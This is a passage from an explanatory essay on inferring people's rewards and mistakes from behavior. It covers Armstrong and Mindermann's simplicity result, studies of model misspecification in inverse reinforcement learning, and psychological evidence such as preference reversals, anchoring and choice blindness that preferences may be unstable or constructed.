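We dismiss the angels because they complicate the theory without improving it, and perhaps we can dismiss the perverse café lover for the same reason. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. Under the usual conversion of this measure to probabilities, each extra bit halves a theory's probability.

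Running a planner on its reward gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits can therefore be turned into a program for the policy by adding a few instructions, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy has a million bits and the extra instructions take 100. Every pair that fits must then have at least 999,900 bits. Three strange pairs come close to this minimum, because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code:

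- a planner that always produces the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

None of them contains information about what the person wants. The reversed pair is also about as simple as the true one, since it adds only the two minus signs. An observer who favors simpler pairs therefore can't tell whether the person loves the café or hates it.

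Armstrong and Mindermann count two pairs as equally simple if their lengths differ by less than some small constant. Even a small difference can matter, because a gap of ten bits makes one pair about a thousand times as probable as the other. Still, I would not expect the true pair to be reliably shorter than the reversed one, since a program that looks for the smallest number is no longer than one that looks for the largest.

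Favoring simplicity misleads most if the true pair is also longer than the strange ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove. A believable account of someone's mistakes has to include a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of the buyers' biases would have to include the size of each effect. Observers also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so the account has to include choices that the policy doesn't determine.

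In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer of an earlier draft called this a strong assumption that the paper did not justify. The reviewer found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score, but still thought the first theorem added little to Everitt's work.

The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the code for the true pair is "0" and the code for every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number, have short programs. This requirement seems fair for any language programmers would want to use, though there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

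Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If long running times count against a pair, the fixed habit still scores well because it runs the policy only once. If only the reward has to be simple, a reward of 0 for everything is the simplest. If only the planner has to be simple, the immediate-reward planner is the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three strange pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a pair could still pass by using the fixed habit in some situations and the immediate-reward planner in the rest. The reversed pair would also pass if the true pair did.

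Simple explanations are still useful for ordinary prediction. An observer who has seen only thirty of a person's lunches doesn't know the person's whole policy, and will probably predict the next lunch better by assuming that the person likes the café but has a weakness for doughnuts than by relying on a list of thirty unrelated habits.

### What people assume about one another

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Two such assumptions are that people rarely choose what they like least and that regret is a sign of a mistake.

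Even a rough assumption of this kind helps. Suppose the observer of the doughnut purchase thinks there is a 60% chance that the person is rational, a 10% chance that they are perverse, and a 15% chance of each fixed habit. Someone who likes doughnuts better then has a 75% chance of buying one, and someone who likes the café better has a 25% chance. If the observer initially considers both tastes equally likely, the purchase raises the probability that the person likes doughnuts better from 50% to 75%. Seeing the same purchase another hundred times would leave it at 75%. But if the observer also sees the person choose the cheaper of two identical doughnuts, and assumes that everyone would rather pay less, the observer can rule out perversity, which raises the probability to 83%.

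Agreement between observers doesn't make their assumptions correct, and assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways.

A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows how easily a plausible assumption can lead to a wrong conclusion. An AI system might conclude that a coffee drinker would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it. It might also conclude that people want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it, because anyone who tried it would afterwards act like someone who wanted it. Both conclusions fit the behavior, so to reject the second, the system needs an assumption about which experiences teach people what they want and which damage their judgment.

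The process that produces the behavior may also provide evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from a very confident opponent, Bob. She may want the money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is above or below one half. The observer would need to know which part of the program represents that estimate, and identifying the corresponding part of a human brain would be much harder. In practice, most people would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards and rely on the usual assumptions about people.

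### Inferring beliefs from a known goal

When someone's goal is clear, an observer can assume it and infer their beliefs. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin do this with bets, assuming that people prefer more money to less. Someone at the doughnut shop could be offered a choice between $10 if the café is open and a 30% chance of $10 from a random draw. If they choose the draw, they presumably think the café is less than 30% likely to be open. Ignorance would then be a much better explanation of why they chose the doughnut.

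Professional tennis offers a similar test with far more at stake. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, assumed that servers want to win and studied whether they aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. If both players were choosing as well as possible, every direction would give the server the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise the server could gain by using the better direction more often. For most of the elite players they studied, the chances differed. They calculated that the best serving strategy would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic didn't adapt.

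Anderson and colleagues then asked why the players fell short. They fitted three models, in which the server plans for the current serve, the current point or the whole game, and used each to infer what the server must believe about the chances of success in each direction. The current-point model usually fitted best. The players' strategies were close to the best available given the beliefs inferred with this model, but those beliefs did not match the actual results of their serves. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute most of the loss to wrong beliefs rather than an inability to optimize.

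This division between beliefs and planning depends on the assumed goal. A server who was protecting a sore shoulder, or who enjoyed long rallies, would appear to have false beliefs about where to serve. The size of the losses is also uncertain. Several earlier studies, including one with nearly 500,000 serves, found that servers were about equally likely to win whichever direction they chose. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result to their more detailed model, which includes serves at the body, the score and the directions of the two previous first serves.

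Even when we know an agent's goal and it chooses perfectly, its choices don't fully reveal its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned how each affects patients' blood pressure and health. Doctors want to use it for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. In one model of the body that fits everything the system has seen, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In another model that fits equally well, the figures are 80% and 40%. The system's past choices don't show which model it uses, so we can't use them to predict which treatment it will pick. Bellot and colleagues also show that in other cases, past behavior is enough to rule out some choices.

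### Learning the mistakes along with the reward

Few goals are as clear as winning a tennis match, so researchers have also tried to infer people's goals and mistakes together. Evans and his co-authors listed possible mistakes in advance, such as hyperbolic discounting, and inferred both what a person wants and which of those mistakes the person makes. This works only if the list includes the mistakes the person actually makes.

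In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, without specifying the person's biases in advance. This sometimes led to better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias did. But the network was only an approximate planner, and using it in place of an exact one reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers will need to combine flexible learning with what they already know about human biases.

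Mistakes can also be informative if the observer understands them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the move. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

People who are still finding out what they like pose a different problem. A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, so the early choices are poor evidence of taste. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyze two kinds of learner in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. The first kind's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks toward zero over time. An observer can find this learner's favorite by guessing that it is whatever they chose last. But no method is guaranteed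 to reveal how much better the favorite is, because the learner may stop choosing anything else. The second kind comes to follow the softmax rule and keeps choosing every option occasionally, so an observer can also estimate the differences between the rewards by counting the choices. These results are mathematical, and they apply to film viewers only to the extent that viewers learn in one of these ways.

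People also differ in how far ahead they look, and the same person may look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in two computer games, one in which 52 people crossed a road and one in which 47 people overtook cars on a highway. Its method infers a single reward for each game and lets the planning depth vary with the situation. It predicted 64.7% of actions in the road-crossing game, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In the highway game, it predicted 71.8%, compared with 62.9% for the standard method.

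Better prediction is weak evidence that the method found what the players wanted, because plain imitation, which uses no reward, predicted 68.9% and 79.4% of actions. More encouragingly, the inferred rewards didn't depend heavily on how far ahead players were assumed to plan. Rewards from the two methods correlated at about 0.75 in the road-crossing game and 0.86 in the highway game, almost as closely as rewards from repeated runs of the same method. But both methods assume that players plan well within their planning horizon, so they could share a mistake.

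Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred planning depth with questionnaires. Claims about people's minds need this kind of outside check. Players whose planning depth varied less tended to be more anxious, but the correlation was only −0.30 and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for game score. In the highway game, the change in planning depth near another car was related to impulsiveness, but the estimated change differed considerably between training runs.

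### Is there a rational agent beneath the mistakes?

All these methods assume that the person has a preference but makes mistakes in acting on it. Many welfare economists make the same assumption. They try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without errors of attention, information, reasoning or self-control, and use this to judge which policies make people better off. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification. They object that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, although psychologists have found no such agent.

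Infante and colleagues' first example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already been given the mug wanted $7.12 to part with it. One economist could say the mug is worth $3.12 and owners exaggerate losses by a factor of 2.28. Another could say it is worth $7.12 and people who don't yet own it undervalue gains by the same factor. Both accounts fit both figures exactly. Infante and colleagues accept that the difference looks irrational, but they see no way to tell which price is the mistake.

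Purification makes more sense when there is an objective standard. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for exactly the same electricity has probably made a mistake, but they deny that any comparable standard exists for a choice between cake and fruit. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. If reasoning doesn't determine how to weigh pleasure against health, he can follow the display as Joe does without error, so removing Joe's mistakes would not uncover a preference.

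*On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016) questions this criticism with the case of someone who cares about their health, sometimes binges on sugar and deeply regrets it afterwards. Hausman thinks we can say that this person would prefer fruit if fully rational, without supposing that a rational agent lives inside them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that regret also depends on circumstances. In their example, Joe regrets eating cake when he looks in the mirror. But if he had left his money at home and could afford only fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria.

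*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) gives a more developed reply. It defines a person's purified preferences as those of a coherent version of that person, otherwise changed as little as possible. This coherent version does not have to exist inside the actual person. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. Replacing his intention to choose cake with an intention to choose fruit would make him coherent.

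This avoids the inner agent, but Joe could also become coherent with a different single change, giving up the intention to stay healthy. Beck acknowledges that several coherent versions may be equally close to the actual person, and turns to widely accepted views about what is good for people. Such views might favor the fruit, but an economist can't use them to determine whether the mug is worth $3.12 or $7.12.

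## How far does a slightly wrong model of the person mislead?

An observer who assumes nothing about how people make mistakes can't tell from someone's behavior whether they love a café or hate it. Every method of inferring rewards therefore relies on a model of behavior, and every such model is partly wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Small errors in the model would be tolerable if they caused only small errors in the inferred reward, and better psychology would then steadily improve the results. But if a small error could make the inferred reward completely wrong, even a very good model would be unsafe to rely on.

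### The three standard models

Most IRL methods use one of three behavioral models, which Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out:

- Under optimality, a person always takes an action with the highest long-run value.
- Under Boltzmann rationality, a person follows the softmax rule, but works out long-run values as if all their later choices will be perfect.
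- Under maximum causal entropy, the maximum-entropy model introduced earlier, a person also follows the softmax rule, but with long-run values that allow for randomness in later choices.

The three models predict different behavior from the same reward. Take the earlier café visitor, who gets 1 for each stay at the café and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| Model | Walks to the café when at home | Stays when at the café |
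|---|---|---|
| Optimality | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann rationality | 71% | 87% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 67% | 84% |

Confusing the last two models causes only a small error here. Suppose the visitor is Boltzmann-rational, but a researcher assumes maximum causal entropy and correctly sets the reward for moving between the two places to 0. The researcher would infer a reward of 1.10 for staying at the café and −0.10 for staying home, when the true values are 1 and 0.

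### How far apart are two rewards?

To say how bad an error is in general, researchers need a measure of the distance between two reward functions. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other can mislead, because the size of the difference may not reflect how differently the two functions rank policies. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the person's ranking of policies. Valuing tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0 is numerically almost the same as valuing coffee at 0.01 and tea at 0, yet the rankings are opposite.

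Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions in a way that avoids both problems. They first remove differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as those due to reward shaping. They then rescale both rewards to the same length and take half the straight-line distance between them. This distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order.

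Suppose someone values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0. Subtracting the average gives 1, 0 and −1, and dividing by √2 gives a vector of length 1. A reward that swaps tea and coffee is 0.5 away from this one, and a reward that puts water first and tea last is 1 away. Lowering coffee from 1 to 0.9 moves the reward by only 0.03. Skalse and Abate treat 0.5 as a very large error and call rewards that far apart nearly orthogonal, although by their formula orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart.

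### Which errors can a model tolerate?

Skalse and Abate say that a model tolerates an error if the inferred reward always stays within a chosen distance of the true one. For Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, they prove that this happens exactly when the person acts as the model predicts for someone whose reward is within that distance of the person's own. A drinker who slightly overestimates how good coffee will taste meets this condition, because they act like a Boltzmann-rational drinker who likes coffee slightly more.

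The inference also tolerates errors of any size about how random people are, because these only rescale the rewards. The model that assumes people act optimally does worst. When the allowed distance between the inferred and true rewards is small enough, it tolerates no errors, because the same optimal behavior fits rewards that share a best policy but rank all the others differently.

Skalse and Abate prove that, under both softmax models, an error that barely changes the predictions can still mislead the researcher. If tea is worth 0.01 and coffee 0, softmax predicts tea on 50.25% of days. If the values are reversed, it predicts tea on 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point can therefore lead the researcher to infer the opposite reward. Assuming that rewards are large doesn't help, since softmax depends only on the gap between them. The researcher would have to know that the gap is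 large. If it were at least 1, the share of tea would be either at least 73% or at most 27%, and a small error couldn't hide which drink the person likes better.

This result is less serious than it sounds if the assistant only orders drinks. When the assistant gets a preference of 0.01 backwards, the drinker loses 0.01 a day. That counts as a complete failure because the distance measures the loss relative to the most that was at stake.

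### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

Errors in the discount factor can do more damage. Suppose a firm offers its staff a training course that is unpleasant now and brings a bonus a year later. For one worker, attending the course is worth −89.5, the bonus is worth 100, and skipping the course is worth 0. The worker's discount factor is 0.9 a year, so taking the course is worth

−89.5 + 0.9 × 100 = 0.5,

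and softmax predicts that the worker will take it 62% of the time.

A researcher who knows the values of the bonus and of skipping wants to infer how unpleasant the course is, but assumes a discount factor of 0.91. To explain the 62%, attending must be worth

0.5 − 0.91 × 100 = −90.5.

This is only about 1% too low. But at the worker's actual discount factor, the inferred reward makes the course worth −90.5 + 90 = −0.5, so skipping ranks above attending. Since this is the worker's only decision, the inferred reward is at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one.

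If the firm replaced the bonus with an immediate payment worth 90, the worker would still take the course 62% of the time, but the researcher would predict 38%.

The effect of this mistake depends on the size of the delayed reward. If the bonus were worth 10 and the course −8.5, the same mistake would give −8.6 for the course, and the worker would still appear to favor attending, by 0.4 instead of 0.5. The error in the inferred reward is the error in the discount factor multiplied by the delayed reward, so a large enough delayed reward can make any error in the discount factor reverse the inferred preference.

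Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in every environment where actions affect what happens next. If the assumed discount factor differs from the true one even slightly, no method based on the three standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5 for every possible reward. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely, so a researcher's assumed discount factor could easily be off by more than 0.01.

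They reach the same conclusion about wrong transition probabilities, and illustrate it with skaters on slippery ground. Suppose a skater who pushes off to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One skater gets a reward of 3 for going straight right and 0 for each diagonal, while another gets −3 for straight right and 3 for each diagonal. Pushing right is worth 1 on average to both, and if their rewards for other directions match in the same way, they will behave identically. On firm ground, where every push goes straight, the first would go right and the second left. A researcher who wrongly thinks the ground is firm will infer the same reward for both skaters, and must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

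Skalse and Abate conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". They judge a model by its worst case, so one strange reward is enough to make it fail. Their result doesn't show how often such failures happen. They acknowledge that a researcher could avoid some of them by excluding strange rewards in advance, provided the true reward isn't among them.

### When the error stays small

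*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also shows that, in the worst case, a person's behavior can be arbitrarily close to the model's predictions while the inferred reward is far from the true one. In the paper's example, a person chooses numbers between 0 and 1, and higher numbers normally indicate a higher reward parameter. This person's parameter is close to 0, but they have an unusual tendency to choose numbers extremely close to 1. If the only recorded choice is 1, the researcher will infer a parameter close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide with the choices that the researcher happened to record.

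With two further assumptions, they prove a reassuring bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between person and model.

The divergence is a standard measure of how poorly the model's probabilities match the person's, and c reflects how sharply the fit worsens as the reward parameters move away from their best values. The assumptions are that a single reward fits best and that c is above zero everywhere (strong log-concavity).

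Suppose the true gap between tea and coffee is 1, so softmax predicts tea on 73% of days, but some quirk makes the person choose tea on only 70%. The divergence is then 0.0024. If the researcher knows that the gap lies between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, and the bound limits the error to about 0.21. The researcher would infer a gap of 0.85, so the actual error is 0.15. Because the bound applies to the squared error, the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the error itself.

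This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result because the two papers measure error differently. In the training example, the inferred value of the course is wrong by 1 on a scale of about 90. Hong and colleagues, who compare the numbers directly, would count this as a small error, while Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible. The error will rarely matter if an adviser uses the estimate to compare the course with a month's unpaid leave, but in a close case the advice may be the opposite of what the worker wants. Hong and colleagues say they compare the numbers because some new environments amplify even small differences between rewards, so nobody can put a limit on the loss without knowing where the reward will be used.

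Skalse and Abate object to both assumptions. Behavior rarely singles out one reward, and Hong and colleagues don't establish how often strong log-concavity holds. They do show that it fails in a small grid where going up is best when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the error did shrink as the model improved. They simulated agents that underestimated their chance of slipping or cared too little about the future, and found no case in which a small mismatch caused a large error. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed near-perfect play gave a wrong estimate of where they were trying to land. The estimate improved as the researchers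 mixed in more of a program trained to imitate the players.

These tests were fairly easy because each had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. That leaves little room for the combinations of offsetting rewards that make inference fail in Skalse and Abate's proofs.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume less about people. They replace the probabilistic model with a declared limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible behavior, and keep every reward consistent with all the limits. If someone drinks tea 73% of the time, and we declare that they lose at most 0.3 a day by not always having their favorite, tea could be up to 1.11 better than coffee or up to 0.41 worse. Adding people with the same reward narrows the range. Kim and colleagues prove that in some cases their method's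 error becomes arbitrarily small while the error of maximum-entropy and ranking methods stays constant. But the limits have to be right. With a limit of 0.1, tea could be at most 0.37 better, which would exclude the true gap of 1.

### Biases can be informative

Short-sightedness can reveal a person's rewards, as optimism did in the earlier example of the hole. *Human irrationality* tests this with a simulated driver who has one of four rewards that give different weights to speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, they merged between two other cars whatever their reward, so even an observer who knew how the driver planned gave the correct reward a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. When the driver planned three steps ahead, that probability rose to about 50%, because a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake.

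In another simulation, an agent went to a small reward nearby because it didn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer who assumed ordinary softmax choice concluded that the small reward was nearly as good as the large one. Such errors were sometimes so bad that the observer would have done better to ignore the behavior.

Knowing the type of bias but not its strength often led to better inferences than assuming softmax. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems, but the observer in these simulations chose between at most 64 possible rewards, which probably didn't include the extreme rewards that the theorems depend on. The people were also all simulated. To run the same test on real people, an experimenter would have to know their true rewards.

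### Mistaking which options a person had

A researcher can correctly model how people choose but be wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they prefer flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

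More data makes this worse. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the shopper values the flashy packet 1 unit more or 1 unit less than the plain one. Under softmax, one purchase of the flashy packet raises the probability that the shopper prefers it from 50% to 73%, and ten purchases raise it above 99.99%. Yet the purchases reveal nothing about the shopper's taste, because a shopper who notices only the flashy packet will buy it either way. Samuelson's consistency test has the same weakness, because it treats every affordable basket as one the shopper could have chosen.

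Freedman and colleagues simulated robots that were wrong about which options a person had, using grids containing a goal and patches of lava. For every type of mistake they tried, the median loss was zero, since the robot usually ended up with an equally good plan. But a few losses were very large. The worst came when the person didn't have the best option, the robot thought they did, and the person also had options that the robot didn't know about. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the one they would like least among the options the robot thinks they have, so the robot infers the opposite of what they want.

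A more realistic simulation had a similar result. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. So they demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that they had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Its mistaken inference reduced the reward by 0.666, where reaching the goal was worth 2.

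Freedman and colleagues prove that these mistakes cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from either set of options and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. The peanut shopper doesn't meet the first condition, because they might well have bought the cheaper packet if they had seen it.

### Making people fit the model

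Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of improving the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who compared short clips of a car moving around a grid. The car lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

The most common model in RLHF assumes that people prefer the clip that earns more points, while a rival model assumes that they prefer the clip with better decisions. Suppose one three-move clip collects two coins while driving away from the destination, and another heads straight for the destination without reaching it. The first earns −1 and the second −3, so the common model predicts that people will choose the first. The rival model predicts that they will choose the second, because the detour loses more points in extra moves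 than the coins add.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways of making people's answers fit one model or the other:

| Intervention | People per group | Closer to the points model? | Closer to the decisions model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's score under the model | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to use the model | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training them, then switching to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
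| Changing only the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

For the last of these, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". In another experiment, with random tunnels, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to try to move people toward a third model, based on how good a position the car ends up in. The question did not significantly move people toward that model, but it did significantly move them toward the decisions model. So even in a simple game, it was hard to predict how a question's wording would change the answers.

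The rewards learned from the answers usually improved too. But training people to use the points model in the original game led to worse learned rewards than no training, even though their answers fit the model much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards under the points model. Answers can therefore fit a model well and still lead to an inaccurate reward.

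They say their methods leave people's underlying reward unchanged and affect only how people express it. That assumption is reasonable in these experiments because they had taught everyone the scoring rules. The target was therefore fixed and known, so they could check the learned reward against it, and training people to report it in a standard way plausibly improved the measurement.

There is no such answer key when people judge by their own standards. Suppose a firm training a household robot asks a parent which of two clips shows better immediate outcomes. The parent might choose the one where the robot quickly tidies a child's toys, even though they would rather it helped the child tidy them. The answers would fit the points model better, but they would measure the parent's view of immediate outcomes, and the firm would be wrong to treat this as everything the parent wants from the robot.

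Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately ask people to judge both outcomes and decisions. A person can judge that winning a lottery is better than losing it and still think that buying the ticket was a mistake. To combine the two kinds of judgment, a developer has to record which question each person answered, since an algorithm that treated the judgment about winning as a judgment about buying the ticket would learn that people should buy lottery tickets.

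## Do people have stable preferences for a method to find?

Several well-known experiments suggest that when people judge by their own standards rather than by rules they have been taught, they may have no preference until someone asks for one. Psychologists call a preference formed in this way "constructed". It depends on the wording and setting of the question, so two researchers could infer opposite preferences from the same person without either misreading the data.

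### Choosing one bet but paying more for the other

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared people's choices between bets with the prices they put on each bet. In a typical pair, one bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The other has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the first bet, which almost always wins, but put a higher price on the second. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they chose the safer one.

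An economist who saw only these students' choices would conclude that they preferred the safer bet, but their prices alone would suggest the opposite. The usual explanation is that people naming a dollar price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough, while people choosing between the bets pay more attention to the chance of winning.

Two other economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, suspected that the students had no reason to answer carefully. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with real money and still found the reversals, as other laboratories have many times since. As with the two prices for the coffee mugs, nobody has shown which answer is the mistake. But the two bets are worth almost the same, and these results don't suggest that people would choose a bet worth $1 over one worth $4.

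### Prices anchored to a random number

The social security number experiment, mentioned earlier as an example of a bias, was one of six that Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec published in *Coherent Arbitrariness* in 2003. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* describes its design. Business students saw products worth between $10 and $100, such as computer equipment, wine and chocolates. They turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay. The 20% of students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered about $16.

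The students' offers were still orderly. For example, nearly all of them would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. This is a problem for anyone who relies on Samuelson's consistency test, because a shopper whose first price was arbitrary could pass it for years by pricing everything else sensibly in relation to that price. If the same shopper had a different social security number, their demand for every product might have been different, and they might still have passed.

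Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a study by Drew Fudenberg and co-authors that found "very weak anchoring effects" for common goods. The research-methods blog Data Colada defends the original paper. It discusses a replication of another of the experiments, in which people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. The effect was smaller in cents but similar in relative terms. Data Colada also checked for selective reporting, which tends to produce many results that are only just statistically significant, and found that most of the original results were comfortably significant. One of the blog's authors successfully repeats the social security experiment with a class every year. The effect is probably real, but its size varies too much for the keyboard prices to be a guide to ordinary shopping.

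### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed students pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Students missed 308 of the 354 swaps, or 87%, according to *This is the person you selected* (2014), and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence* reports that students voiced suspicions about roughly another 10% of the swaps afterwards, which leaves about three-quarters unnoticed.

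Choice blindness, as Johansson and Hall called this, also occurs in other settings, though not always as strongly. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that people noticed 33% to 50% of swaps when the choices concerned moral attitudes. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* analyzed what people said after missing a swap and found that 62% kept to their original preference, while 20% implied that it had changed. People also report more swaps when the experimenter seems incompetent, so some of their silence comes from trusting the experimenter.

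In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people who are handed a face they rejected, and accept it as the one they chose, favor that face in later choices. Wu reports that they do. If so, telling people what they prefer can partly create the preference.

Wu tried the trick on the kind of task that developers use to train reward models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses. Four times per person, Wu presented the rejected response on the next page as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. They detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

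Wu takes these results as a challenge to the assumption that raters' preferences reflect stable internal states. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the swaps came after the choices. A developer's training data would contain the original choice, and a person can choose between two unfamiliar paragraphs for good reasons and still forget a minute later which one they chose. Some participants' explanations also fit their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

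Asking the same question again is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and favored the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Softmax could account for these results. Someone who picks one response 80% of the time will make the same choice again in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeats, and someone with a weaker preference will do so less often.

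### Opinions that people don't hold

The same instability could also mean that some people have firm preferences and others have none. The political scientist Philip Converse made this argument about survey answers in 1964. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and the answers from different years correlated only weakly. Answers four years apart correlated about as strongly as answers two years apart, but if people had been gradually changing their minds, the four-year correlation should have been weaker. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, Converse concluded that a minority held a firm opinion and the rest answered almost at random.

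An answer from someone who holds no opinion is a non-attitude. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the pattern of answers.

Later surveys have found similar instability, but political scientists disagree about its cause. In 1975 Christopher Achen argued that much of it came from vague questions, and that people's opinions looked fairly stable once he corrected for measurement error.

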